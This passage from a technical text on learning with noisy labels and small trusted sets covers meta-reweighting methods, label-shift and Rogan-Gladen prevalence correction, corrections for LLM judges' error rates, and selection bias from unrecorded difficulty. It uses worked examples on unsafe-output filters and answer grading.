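In *Meta-Weight-Net*, Shu, Xie and colleagues (2019) replaced the separate weight for each example with a small neural network that takes an example's loss and outputs its weight, and they used the trusted set to train this network. It learned to give more weight to examples with larger losses when the data had rare classes, and less weight to them when the data had random label errors. On Clothing1M, a million shop photographs with labels taken from the sellers' text, the weight first rose with the loss and then fell. Shu and colleagues interpreted this as emphasizing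 informative hard cases while suppressing wrong labels. Accuracy rose from 68.9% to 73.7%, with 7,000 clean images as the target.

Sharing one curve makes the weights more stable during training, but it gives the same weight to any two cases with the same loss, even if one is a hard case with a correct label and the other is an easy case with a wrong label. If the trusted cases are all easy, the target gives the network little reward for keeping cases with large losses.

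In *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Deep Learning under Distribution Shift*, Fang, Lu and colleagues (2020) objected that learning to reweight has no correct set of weights to estimate and only minimizes the loss on a very small clean set, which it may overfit. They went back to importance weights, this time to make the training data match the target distribution. For images, estimating these weights requires good features, but learning those features from biased data requires the weights. Their method, *dynamic importance weighting*, therefore alternates between estimating the weights and training the model. In each batch, it computes losses with the current model, uses kernel mean matching to choose weights that make the training losses match the trusted ones, and then updates the model.

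On CIFAR-10 with 40% random label flips, matching raw images gave 44% accuracy, matching losses from a fixed, pretrained model gave 76%, and the dynamic version gave 80%. In a test with rare classes, where the true weights were known, the dynamic version's weights were also much closer to the true weights than those produced by learning to reweight.

Fang and colleagues assume that the trusted cases come from the test distribution and that every kind of case in that distribution also occurs in the training data. An all-easy trusted set satisfies the second condition, so nothing in the calculation fails. The correct importance weight for every hard case in the pool is simply zero. (A later extension, generalized importance weighting, deals with targets that contain kinds of cases missing from the training data.)

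### What an easy target does to hard cases

A small example shows how the gradient rule can go wrong. Suppose the owner trains a logistic model to classify answers as right ($+1$) or wrong ($-1$) from two features. The first is $1$ if the reasoning reads well and $-1$ if it reads badly. The second is $2$ if the answer passes a technical check and $-2$ if it fails. The check applies only to hard problems, so the second feature is $0$ on every easy problem.

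On easy problems, right answers read well and wrong ones read badly. The reverse is true on hard problems, where the answers that read well fail the check.

When both coefficients are zero, a case with features $x$ and label $y$ has the gradient $-yx/2$. This is $(-\tfrac12, 0)$ for every easy trusted case and $(\tfrac12, -1)$ for every hard one. The table gives $\bar g \cdot g_i$ for four kinds of pool case. A case gets weight if this value is positive and is dropped if it is negative.

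| Pool case | Weak label | Target all easy | Target 5% hard | Target 30% hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Correct | 0.25 | 0.225 | 0.10 |
| Easy | Wrong | −0.25 | −0.225 | −0.10 |
| Hard | Correct | −0.25 | −0.175 | 0.20 |
| Hard | Wrong | 0.25 | 0.175 | −0.20 |

When all the trusted cases are easy, the method keeps only the correct labels on easy cases and only the wrong labels on hard ones. A correct label on a well-written wrong answer trains the model to rely less on good writing. This hurts its performance on easy problems, so the method removes the label's weight. The wrong label on the same answer is consistent with the easy cases, so it keeps its weight. The result is the same when 5% of the trusted cases are hard, as in the running example. The method sorts the labels correctly only when more than a sixth of the trusted cases are hard.

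If all 3,000 hard cases in the pool were of this kind, the first training step would use 6,650 correct easy labels and 1,200 wrong hard ones. The error rate among these labels would be 15.3%, close to the original 15.5%, but the model would start to treat a failed check as a sign of a right answer. An all-easy trusted set could not reveal this, because the check is zero on all of its cases.

Real hard cases are more varied than this. For some, the writing may give no clue, so the first feature is zero. With an all-easy target, the dot product of their gradients with $\bar g$ is zero, whether their labels are right or wrong. Ren and colleagues' rule drops them all. A version that starts every weight at one half and then adjusts it would leave them all at one half, so the wrong labels among them would count as much as the right ones.

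The owner can combine the two uses if the trusted subset contains some hard cases. Multiplying the trusted losses by the importance weights from the previous section turns the 5% column into the 30% column, which corrects the sorting.

*Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels* (Zhang, Holtz and colleagues, 2025) proves conditions under which the sorting works. In very wide networks with suitable step sizes, the weights of correctly labeled examples rise to 1 and those of wrongly labeled examples fall to 0. The simplest version of the proof assumes that a training step on one example moves the model's output in the same direction on examples of the same class and in the opposite direction on examples of the other class. The hard cases above break this assumption because a well-written wrong answer resembles an easy right one. The paper also proves versions with weaker conditions, but these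 still require the classes to be separable by similarity after an adjustment.

The earlier finding that positive weights often stop mattering in large networks doesn't apply to this result, because a weight of exactly 0 removes an example. But once the model fits the trusted cases, $\bar g$ is close to zero and approximation errors dominate, so wrongly labeled examples can regain weight. In an experiment with handwritten digits, the weights of wrongly labeled examples rose slightly and slowly. The model fits easy trusted cases faster, so they probably stop providing a useful signal sooner.

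### Experiments with easy and hard targets

In *Improving Generalization via Meta-Learning on Hard Samples*, Jain, Suggala and Shenoy (2024) tested how much the choice of target matters. They trained an ordinary classifier and ranked the examples by margin, the probability it gave to the labeled class minus the highest probability it gave to any other class. They then set aside the easy examples (highest margins), the hard examples (lowest margins) or a random selection as the target, and trained a new model on the rest with learned example weights.

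On ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs in 1,000 classes, a pretrained vision model reached these accuracies:

| Target for the weights | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Easy examples | 83.17% |
| Random examples | 83.87% |
| Hard examples | 85.09% |
| No reweighting | 84.11% |

So reweighting toward easy examples was worse than not reweighting. The ranking from worst to best was easy, random, hard on nearly all the datasets tested, and it largely held when the test images came from a different source, such as another country's eye clinics.

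Using drawings, paintings and sculptures of the ImageNet classes as the target raised accuracy on other such artworks from 46.1% to 49.1%, and on ordinary photographs from 75.7% to 76.1%. Adding the artworks to the training data instead raised accuracy on artworks only to 47.4% and lowered accuracy on photographs to 74.9%.

The differences are small, and setting examples aside as a target also changes what remains for training. ImageNet's labels are mostly correct, so the main comparison shows what happens when the input mix is wrong but provides little evidence about catching wrong labels. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their way of choosing hard examples doesn't compete well when label noise is very high. A low margin can mean a hard case or a wrong label, so anyone who picks hard cases this way needs trusted labels for them.

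Wu, Stein and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Select Pivotal Samples for Meta Re-weighting*, also found that performance depends heavily on which examples are in the target. They cluster the pool to choose which examples to clean.

### Drawing the reference set from the pool

Taking the target from the pool itself avoids depending on an unrepresentative trusted subset. *Learning Fast Sample Re-weighting Without Reward Data* (2021) replaced the trusted set with a stand-in drawn from the pool and updated during training. Hoang, Belagiannis and colleagues (2022), in *Maximising the Utility of Validation Sets for Imbalanced Noisy-label Meta-learning*, choose the stand-in more deliberately. They treat pool examples with small losses as probably correctly labeled and pick an equal number of these per class, preferring examples whose gradients resemble those of many others and whose features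 are typical of their class.

This worked well on image benchmarks. With 80% of CIFAR-10's labels flipped at random, the method reached 95.0% accuracy, despite 20 to 45% of its reference set being mislabeled late in training. A method given ten clean images per class reached 93.7%. With correct labels but 200 times as many images in the largest class as in the smallest, it reached 74.9%, compared with 68.9% for Meta-Weight-Net.

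Hard cases often have large losses even when they are labeled correctly, so selecting by small loss can recreate the easy trusted subset that the owner wanted to avoid. Hoang and colleagues found that picking the examples the model was most confident about did worse than picking at random. They also list confirmation bias as a limitation, because a single model helps choose the examples that guide its training.

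Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Set a Thief to Catch a Thief*, drop the selection and use a random half of the noisy pool as the reference set. They use it to correct the labels in the other half, then redraw the halves and repeat. This can work because random label errors lower every model's score without changing which model is best. With two classes and an error rate $e$ that is the same for every case, a model with true accuracy $a$ agrees with the noisy labels at a rate of

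$$e + (1 - 2e)\,a.$$

At the running example's error rate of 15.5%, a perfect model would score 84.5% and a model with 90% accuracy would score 77.6%. The reference set also has to be large enough to measure such differences. Under the bound that Wang and colleagues use, a fixed model's score on 5,000 cases is within 1.9 points of its long-run value with 95% probability.

On CIFAR-10 with 80% random flips, correcting labels against a random noisy set made 92.6% of them correct. A reference set chosen by small loss gave 74.4%, one chosen by clustering gave 84.3%, and one chosen by agreement with neighboring examples failed completely. The noisy set was about as useful as 1,500 to 3,000 clean labels. In *Do We Really Need Gold Samples for Sample Weighting under Label Noise?*, Ghosh and Lan (2021) had already shown that Meta-Weight-Net can work without clean labels if the target uses a loss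 that tolerates label noise, such as mean absolute error. On benchmarks, their method performed as well as methods that used gold labels.

A random slice has the same mix of easy and hard cases as the pool, apart from chance, so it corrects the mismatch of inputs but not systematic errors in the weak labels. Wang and colleagues' proof assumes that the chance of each mistake depends only on the true class, and that the correct label is more common than any single wrong one. Their method can still work when the first assumption fails. On a version of CIFAR-10 labeled by human annotators, whose mistakes probably depend on the image, their full method reached 95.4% on the noisiest labels, against 93.2% for the best earlier methods they compared.

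It can lead to choosing the worse model when the weak labels are usually wrong about a recognizable kind of case. Suppose 1,200 of the hard cases in the running example are well-written wrong answers, and the weak labels mark 900 of them as right. A model that correctly rejects all 1,200 agrees with 300 of the weak labels, while one that accepts them all agrees with 900. If the models are otherwise identical, the second scores 6 points higher against the pool's weak labels but is 12 points less accurate. Across the whole pool, the weak labels are still right for about 77% of wrong answers and 91% of right ones, so the problem doesn't show up in the error rates for each class.

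A larger noisy reference set wouldn't help. But a thousand trusted labels on randomly chosen cases would include about 120 of these answers, and about 90 of those 120 would have a wrong weak label.

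## Different class proportions in the trusted set and the pool

Trusted sets often contain a much larger share of a rare class than the pool does. Suppose 10% of a chatbot's outputs are unsafe and a simple filter flags suspicious ones. A random sample of 1,000 outputs would include about 100 unsafe ones, so a team studying the filter's mistakes may collect 500 unsafe outputs and 500 safe ones. Medical researchers do the same in case-control studies, which recruit fixed numbers of people with and without a disease.

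A difference in class proportions between the trusted set and the pool is label shift if each class looks the same in both, so that $P(X \mid Y)$ stays the same. Under covariate shift, $P(Y \mid X)$ stays the same instead. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) illustrates label shift with a model that learned to detect pneumonia from chest X-rays when 0.1% of patients had it. During an outbreak, many more patients have pneumonia, but it looks the same on an X-ray. An ambiguous image is then more likely to come from someone who has it, so $P(Y \mid X)$ changes. It would be covariate shift if the clinic began to see older patients, but an image from a patient of a given age was as likely as before to mean pneumonia.

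### What carries over to the pool

The weak labeler sees only the input, so each entry of the noise matrix is

$$P(W=j \mid Y=i) = \sum_x P(W=j \mid x)\,P(x \mid Y=i).$$

Neither factor depends on how common class $i$ is, so under label shift, a noise matrix measured on the trusted set is also right for the pool. A relabeling rule does not carry over, because it uses $P(Y \mid W)$, which by Bayes' rule depends on the class proportions.

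Suppose the filter flags 80% of unsafe outputs (its *sensitivity*) and leaves 90% of safe outputs unflagged (its *specificity*).

| | Trusted set, 50% unsafe | Pool, 10% unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe and flagged | 400 | 800 |
| Unsafe but not flagged | 100 | 200 |
| Safe but flagged | 50 | 900 |
| Safe and not flagged | 450 | 8,100 |
| Flags that are right | 89% | 47% |
| Unflagged outputs that are safe | 82% | 98% |

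A relabeling rule fitted on the trusted set would keep every flag. But in the pool, a flagged output is slightly more likely to be safe than unsafe, and labeling all 10,000 outputs safe would be more accurate (90%) than using the filter (89%).

Differences this large occur in practice. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) describes one detector applied to three pools named after US economic announcements. In two pools, most cases were positive, and on average 95.5% of the detector's detections were correct. In the third, only 10.5% of cases were positive, and 18.3% of detections were correct. Bayes' rule predicted 17.7%, but that calculation used the detector's sensitivity on the third pool and the pool's share of positives, which a user would not normally know.

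### The Rogan-Gladen correction

The team can use the stable noise matrix to work out how many outputs in the pool are unsafe. Let $\theta$ be the true unsafe share, $p$ the share that the filter flags, $s$ the sensitivity and $c$ the specificity. Flags come from unsafe outputs that the filter catches and safe ones that it flags by mistake:

$$p = \theta s + (1-\theta)(1-c) = \theta(s + c - 1) + (1 - c).$$

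Solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + c - 1}{s + c - 1} = \frac{0.17 + 0.90 - 1}{0.80 + 0.90 - 1} = \frac{0.07}{0.70} = 10\%.$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for medical tests in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). The denominator, which statisticians call *Youden's J*, is the same $J$ that measured how much of the training signal remains when the rewards contain errors.

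Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, compare it with four other estimates. In the example, these would give:

| Estimate of the unsafe share | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of trusted labels that are unsafe | 50% |
| Relabeling rule from the trusted set, averaged over the pool | 30% |
| Prediction-powered inference, unweighted | 22% |
| Share of the pool that the filter flags | 17% |
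| Rogan-Gladen | 10% |

This ranking depends on how the team chose its trusted cases. Suppose it had checked 500 flagged and 500 unflagged outputs drawn at random from the pool. The trusted set would again contain too many unsafe outputs, but selection would depend on $W$ instead of $Y$. The relabeling rule would then hold in the pool and give an estimate of 10%. The noise matrix would be wrong, with an apparent sensitivity of 95% and specificity of 65%, which would make the Rogan-Gladen estimate −30%.

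Even when the assumptions hold, the estimate can be imprecise. With $N$ cases in the pool, and $n_1$ unsafe and $n_0$ safe trusted cases, its variance is about

$$\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{N} + \theta^2\,\frac{s(1-s)}{n_1} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{c(1-c)}{n_0}\right].$$

The standard error in the example is 1.8 points, and nearly 90% of the variance comes from uncertainty about the specificity. When unsafe outputs are rare, most of the trusted labels should therefore go to safe ones. A rule from Lee and colleagues would split the 1,000 labels into about 775 safe and 225 unsafe, lowering the standard error to 1.5 points. But if the team could label 1,000 random outputs from the pool, it could count the unsafe ones directly, with a standard error of 0.9 points. The correction is most useful when the trusted labels already exist or when the weak labeler is very accurate.

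Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, estimate HIV prevalence from a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive on a rapid test. Correcting for the test's errors lowers the estimate to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, because the specificity estimate came from only 32 uninfected people in another study.

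### More than two classes

With more classes, the same reasoning gives one equation for each weak label. Lipton and colleagues call the method *black-box shift estimation*, because it works with any predictor, including a biased one. (They later learned that epidemiologists had used a similar estimator in 1966.) It solves for the weight $r_i$ of each class, which is the class's share of the pool divided by its share of the trusted set:

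$$P_{\text{pool}}(W=j) = \sum_i P_{\text{trusted}}(W=j, Y=i)\; r_i.$$

In the example, the two equations are

$$0.17 = 0.40\,r_1 + 0.05\,r_0, \qquad 0.83 = 0.10\,r_1 + 0.45\,r_0,$$

so unsafe cases get a weight of $r_1 = 0.2$ and safe ones $r_0 = 1.8$. The team can use these weights to estimate other quantities too. For example, the filter is right on 85% of the trusted set, and weighting the cases gives its true accuracy on the pool, 89%. Lipton and colleagues list three conditions: label shift holds, every class in the pool appears in the trusted set, and the matrix of joint probabilities is invertible, meaning that the equations have exactly one solution.

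*Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) describes a maximum-likelihood method that uses a classifier's probabilities instead of its labels.

1. Start with the class proportions of the trusted set.
2. Multiply each case's class probabilities by the current proportions divided by the trusted ones, and rescale them to sum to one.
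3. Average the results over the pool to get new proportions.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the proportions stop changing.

If the filter's flag is the only information about each output, the estimated unsafe share falls from 50% to 30%, 20%, 16% and 14% in the first four rounds and eventually settles at 10%. The relabeling rule's estimate of 30% comes from stopping after one round. The procedure also corrects the relabeling rule, lowering the probability that a flagged output is unsafe from 89% to 47%.

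Saerens and colleagues trained a neural network on equal numbers of positives and negatives, then tested it on data with 10% positives. Maximum likelihood put the share of positives at 14.7%, and the matrix method put it at 18.1%. Although both estimates were too high, using them to adjust the network's probabilities raised its accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6% and 93.1%, respectively. Part of the matrix method's error may come from measuring the matrix on the training data, where the network probably made fewer mistakes.

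Maximum likelihood can be more precise because it distinguishes a flag with 99% confidence from one with 51%, while the matrix method counts them equally. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020) attributes the difference in precision to this lost information and reports mean squared errors two to ten times lower for maximum likelihood. However, the paper's guarantee requires calibrated probabilities as well as an invertible matrix. Earlier experiments had found maximum likelihood worse than the matrix method when it used a neural network's raw probabilities. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) adds that the classifier has to be reasonably accurate.

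### Weak labels that barely separate the classes

If the filter flags safe and unsafe outputs equally often, $J$ is zero and the share of flags contains no information about $\theta$. When $J$ is just above zero, $\theta$ can be estimated, but small errors change the estimate greatly, because an error of one percentage point in the share of flags moves it by $1/J$ percentage points.

*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025) reports that the smallest judge it tested approved about 88% of right answers and 79% of wrong ones on a sample from VerifyBench. Its approval rate on a pool would therefore range only from about 79%, if every answer were wrong, to about 88%, if every answer were right. Here $J$, the difference between the two rates, is 0.09, so an error of one percentage point in the approval rate becomes an error of about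 11 points in the estimate.

Asking the same judge repeatedly adds little information. Zhang and Martinez found that ten verdicts from one model carried as much information as one to two independent verdicts on this sample. When $J$ was small, adding trusted labels improved the estimate of the share of right answers but did not help identify which answers were right.

With many classes, the matrix can be nearly singular even if the weak labels are mostly accurate. Suppose annotators recognize most animals but label wolves and huskies the same way. The equations then determine the total number of wolves and huskies but not how many of each there are. Lipton and colleagues' bound on the squared error of the weights grows with $1/\sigma_{\min}^2$, where $\sigma_{\min}$, the matrix's smallest singular value, is close to zero when the matrix is nearly singular. The team can merge the two classes,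 or use a classifier's probabilities if they separate the classes better than the weak labels do.

### Subtler positives in the pool

All of these methods assume that unsafe outputs in the trusted set resemble those in the pool. They may not if the team collected well-known examples, such as explicit threats, while many of the pool's unsafe outputs are subtly wrong medical advice. Suppose the filter catches only 40% of the unsafe outputs in the pool. It now flags

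$$0.10 \times 0.40 + 0.90 \times 0.10 = 13\%,$$

and the correction turns this into $(0.13 - 0.10)/0.70 = 4.3\%$. The team would expect about 430 unsafe outputs when there are 1,000. The uncorrected figure of 13% is closer to the truth.

If $\Delta s$ and $\Delta c$ are the pool's sensitivity and specificity minus the trusted set's, the error in the estimate is

$$\frac{\theta\,\Delta s - (1-\theta)\,\Delta c}{J},$$

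where $J$ comes from the trusted set. Because safe outputs are nine times as common here, a small change in specificity matters as much as a large change in sensitivity.

| Filter's performance in the pool | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flagged | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in the trusted set | 80% | 90% | 17% | 10% |
| Subtler unsafe outputs | 40% | 90% | 13% | 4.3% |
| Safe outputs that look worse | 80% | 85% | 21.5% | 16.4% |
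| Both | 40% | 85% | 17.5% | 10.7% |

In the last row the two errors nearly cancel, so the estimate is almost right although the filter misses 60% of the unsafe outputs.

None of these results would look suspicious to the team. An estimate below 0% or above 100% would show that the error rates are wrong or poorly measured, but if the only change is that unsafe outputs are subtler, this would happen only if the sensitivity fell below 10%. A classifier's scores allow a partial check, because the reweighted trusted set should have the same score distribution as the pool. But if subtle unsafe outputs get the same scores as safe ones, the distributions will match and the estimate will still be too low. More generally, Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues (2026) note in *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* that unlabeled data is usually not enough to identify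 which type of shift has occurred. They give the example of cybersecurity, where new kinds of attack change what the malicious class looks like.

Social media companies may want to know what share of views, rather than posts, goes to content that breaks their rules, so widely seen posts count more. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) points out that widely seen, risky posts may be harder to label. Error rates from a conveniently collected trusted set would then give the wrong correction, even if they were right for the average post.

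### Correcting the verdicts of language-model judges

Many recent uses of the Rogan-Gladen correction involve language models that judge other models' answers. Lee and colleagues tested it on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies. They used 10% of the votes to measure a judge's error rates and the other 90% to check the corrected win rates of six models. The 95% intervals for these win rates contained the true rate 95 to 99% of the time. Both parts were random samples of the same votes, so the experiment doesn't test whether error rates carry over to new models or questions.

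Fiedler (2026) tested this in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* by measuring a judge's error rates on the answers of one model, Qwen 2.5 7B, and reusing them for another, Gemma 3 12B. The judges saw each model's reasoning without its final answer. On biology questions, one judge, Mistral Large, accepted 99% of Qwen's correct responses but only 75% of Gemma's. Its specificity was low for both models, at 40% for Qwen and 35% for Gemma. Gemma's true accuracy was 76.6%. The judge's raw verdicts gave an estimate of 69.9%, but correcting them with the error rates measured on Qwen gave 24.4%, which is 52 points too low. The formula above predicts about 46 of those points.

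The correction also ranked the two models in the wrong order. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the corrected estimate put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points behind. Measuring the error rates on Gemma's own answers didn't make the Rogan-Gladen estimate usable, because $J$ was only 0.09 and the interval for Gemma's accuracy ran from 0 to 100%. Prediction-powered inference with labels from both models correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead, at about 15 points.

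Fiedler recommends checking that $J$ is reasonably large and similar for every model under comparison. This requires trusted labels for each model, which removes much of the benefit of sharing error rates. The check can also miss problems. On mathematics questions, the two models' values of $J$ were not clearly different and their true accuracies were within 0.3 points, yet the shared correction with the same judge estimated Gemma to be 8.9 points less accurate, with an interval that excluded zero.

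A trusted set can also have too few labels of one class. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to find recommended titles that don't exist in a catalog. For the film catalog MovieLens, the judge's specificity was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. The paper kept the raw rates as its main results. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had more labels. It estimated error rates from 164 pairs of review comments, applied them to 65,704 pairs, and lists its assumption that the rates are constant as a limitation.

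A judge's error rates also vary with the kind of mistake. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders. Its judge was better at catching problems visible in a single reply, such as an answer in the wrong language, than problems spread over several turns, such as an item wrongly added to the cart. A trusted set of single-reply problems would therefore overstate the judge's sensitivity. In one batch of 100 conversations, the automatic pass/fail check flagged none, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. No correction can recover the defect rate from a check that never flags defects. The judge's written comments, which the check did not use, mentioned many problems and so would have been a better weak label.

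If a team has fully checked several earlier pools, it can measure how far its corrected estimates have usually been off. Wilkins-Reeves, Darmon and Sinha (2026), in *Estimate Level Adjustment For Inference With Proxies Under Random Distribution Shifts*, subtract the average past error and widen the interval to reflect how much the errors varied. For example, suppose past estimates were 2 points too low on average, and the errors had a standard deviation of 3 points beyond sampling noise. An estimate of 10% with a standard error of 1.8 points becomes

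$$12\% \pm 1.96\sqrt{1.8^2 + 3^2} \approx 12\% \pm 7 \text{ points}.$$

If there are only a few earlier pools, the interval should be even wider, because the average error and its spread are also uncertain. The method assumes that the error in the new pool comes from the same distribution as the past errors, so it offers little protection against a kind of unsafe output that none of the earlier pools contained.

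## Trusted labels selected on difficulty that nobody recorded

Weighting worked in the running example because the 50 hard cases with trusted labels resembled the other 2,950. Suppose instead that hard cases come in two kinds, and nothing in the owner's records separates them. Half are tractable, meaning that a good checker can usually settle them, and the weak labels are right on 85% of these. The other half are stubborn, and the weak labels are right on only 35%. The average over all hard cases is still 60%. But 45 of the 50 that checkers settled were tractable, so the weak labels' accuracy on those 50 is

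$$\frac{45 \times 0.85 + 5 \times 0.35}{50} = 80\%.$$

The weighted estimate for the pool is $0.7 \times 0.95 + 0.3 \times 0.80 = 90.5\%$. This is closer to the true value of 84.5% than the unweighted estimate of 94.25%, but still too high. The weights are right, but they can't correct for a difference between checked and unchecked cases within the hard group. Splitting the pool into finer groups won't help either if, within each group, the cases that checkers can settle are the ones the weak labeler tends to get right.

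### Three kinds of missing labels

Statisticians treat the unchecked cases as missing data. They sort missing data into three kinds, using a scheme that goes back to Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, who asked when an analyst can ignore the process that made the data missing. For trusted labels, the three kinds are:

- **Missing completely at random:** every case had the same chance of getting a trusted label, as when the owner draws 1,000 cases by lottery.
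- **Missing at random:** the chance depends only on recorded features, so that $P(S=1 \mid X, W, Y) = P(S=1 \mid X, W)$. Checkers may prefer easy cases if the records show which cases are easy.
- **Missing not at random:** the chance still depends on the true label after accounting for $X$ and $W$.

*Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* illustrates the difference with a weighing scale that fails more often on soft surfaces. The lost weights are missing at random if someone recorded the surface, but missing not at random if the scale fails more often under heavy objects.

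The importance weights rely on the covariate shift assumption, which is the same as missing at random when $W$ is counted among the features. Unrecorded difficulty breaks this assumption. Checkers settled 40 of the 1,800 hard cases whose weak label was right (2.2%), but only 10 of the 1,200 whose weak label was wrong (0.8%). Each of the 40 should therefore represent 45 cases, and each of the 10 should represent 120. To calculate those weights, the owner would have to know how many weak labels are wrong, which is what the weights were supposed to help estimate.

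Prediction-powered inference has the same weakness. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) point out in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* that the method corrects too little if the weak labels' errors are smaller on checked cases than elsewhere. They demonstrated the problem on 46,418 housing records with known prices by making expensive homes 2, 5 or 10 times as likely to have a visible price, then estimating how price relates to income, night lighting and road length. All six methods they tried gave biased estimates, including one that used only the visible prices, and the bias generally grew as the selection became stronger.

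### Two pools with the same records

The owner can't detect the problem by examining the data more closely, because two pools can have identical inputs, weak labels, trusted labels and easy cases but still differ in their hard cases.

| | Pool A | Pool B |
|---|---|---|
| Checked hard cases, weak label right | 40 | 40 |
| Checked hard cases, weak label wrong | 10 | 10 |
| Unchecked hard cases, weak label right | 2,360 | 1,760 |
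| Unchecked hard cases, weak label wrong | 590 | 1,190 |
| Weak accuracy on hard cases | 80% | 60% |
| Weak accuracy on the whole pool | 90.5% | 84.5% |

The pools differ only in the true labels of 600 unchecked cases, so their recorded data are identical and any statistical test gives the same result for both. The weighted estimate is right in pool A, where the labels are missing at random, but 6 points too high in pool B, the running example.

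Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008) proved the general version in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*. They take any fitted model in which data are missing not at random, keep everything it implies about the observed data, and replace its predictions for the missing values with those that the missing-at-random assumption implies. The new model fits the observed data exactly as well but predicts different missing values. Pool A is this kind of counterpart to pool B. Analysts sometimes test one assumption against the other, but Molenberghs and colleagues note that such tests are valid only if the alternative model is true, which the data can't establish.

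When several variables are partly missing, the data can sometimes contradict a model of how they came to be missing. Suppose each case has two yes-or-no trusted labels, one for the final answer and one for the reasoning, and either can be absent. A case can then appear in the records in nine ways, which leaves eight free proportions. *On Testability and Goodness of Fit Tests in Missing Data Models* (2022) describes missingness models for this situation that have only seven parameters, so the data can contradict them. This check is not available with a single trusted label per case. *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018) shows that no data can refute the claim that a variable is unrelated to its own missingness.

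Song and colleagues therefore advise justifying the assumption from the study's design and outside knowledge. An owner who doubts the assumption has to replace it with another, and there are three common choices.

### Heckman's selection model

Economists often see an outcome only for people who made a certain choice. For example, they see wages only for women who work. *Sample selection bias as a specification error* (Heckman, 1979) treats the resulting bias as the bias from leaving a variable out of a regression, and proposes estimating that variable and adding it to the regression.

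The model has two equations. A case gets a trusted label if $Z\gamma + v > 0$, where $Z$ contains recorded features and $v$ stands for everything unrecorded that makes a case easier to check. The outcome is $g = X\beta + u$, where $u$ stands for everything unrecorded that affects it. If $u$ and $v$ are jointly normal with correlation $\rho$, $v$ has variance 1 and $u$ has standard deviation $\sigma$, then among checked cases

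$$E[g \mid X, Z, S=1] = X\beta + \rho\sigma\,\lambda(Z\gamma), \qquad \lambda(t) = \frac{\phi(t)}{\Phi(t)},$$

where $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the normal density and cumulative distribution. The last term is the missing variable. Heckman's procedure first uses the whole pool to model which cases got checked, which gives $\lambda$ for each case, and then regresses the outcome on $X$ and $\lambda$ among the checked cases.

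In a version for right-or-wrong outcomes, even a small correlation can inflate observed accuracy. Checkers settled one in 60 hard cases, so the settled cases average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean on $v$. A correlation of 0.23 between being easy to check and being easy to label would then raise observed accuracy to 80% when true accuracy is 60%.

| Assumed correlation | Accuracy on hard cases | Accuracy on the pool |
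|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 90.5% |
| 0.23 | 60% | 84.5% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 76% |

All three rows fit the owner's data equally well, because the hard group supplies one observed accuracy and the model has two unknowns. With richer features, the model can in principle estimate $\rho$ from the curvature of $\lambda$, but the estimate then depends on the errors being normal, which nobody can check for the unchecked cases. The model is much more convincing if $Z$ includes something that affects whether a case gets checked but is unrelated to both its true label and the weak label's mistakes.

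### Comparing lenient and strict decision-makers

Random assignment to different decision-makers can provide such a variable. The best-known examples come from bail hearings, where a judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Anyone who wants to predict which defendants would commit a crime if released has outcomes only for those whom judges released. Judges also see things at the hearing that aren't in the file. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) gave this problem its name.

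In some courts, cases are assigned to judges roughly at random, so a lenient judge and a strict one face similar defendants, even in respects that nobody recorded. Suppose the lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and the strict judge releases 70. Outcomes are recorded for all 90, so a researcher can remove the 20 that an algorithm rates most dangerous, as if it had jailed them, and compare crime among the remaining 70 with crime among the 70 the strict judge released.

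In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues used the assignment of judges to help evaluate an algorithm of this kind. Their simulation suggested that it could reduce crime by up to about 25% without jailing more people, or jail 42% fewer people without increasing crime. They caution that judges may care about things other than the outcome the algorithm predicts.

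This comparison can't evaluate a rule that releases people whom even the lenient judge would jail, and it is imprecise if that judge heard few cases. It also doesn't give the crime rate that would result if everyone went free, which corresponds to the quantity the pool's owner wants. *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024) estimates that rate by plotting misconduct among released defendants against each judge's release rate. Because no judge releases nearly everyone, it extends the trend to a release rate of 100%. In New York City, the paper's algorithm, which also removes racial disparities from its inputs, had an estimated mean squared error 12.1% lower than a conventional algorithm's.

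The owner could do the same with checkers. Suppose three of them each get 400 randomly chosen hard cases and settle as many as they can.

| Checker | Cases settled | Weak labels right among these |
|---|---|---|
| Least able | 80 (20%) | 80% |
| Middle | 200 (50%) | 72.5% |
| Most able | 320 (80%) | 65% |

The accuracy falls by 2.5 points for every 10-point rise in the share settled, so a checker who settled everything would find 60% accuracy. Heckman's model, with a correlation of 0.39 for this new round of checking, predicts 80%, 72% and 65% for the three checkers, and also 60% for all hard cases.

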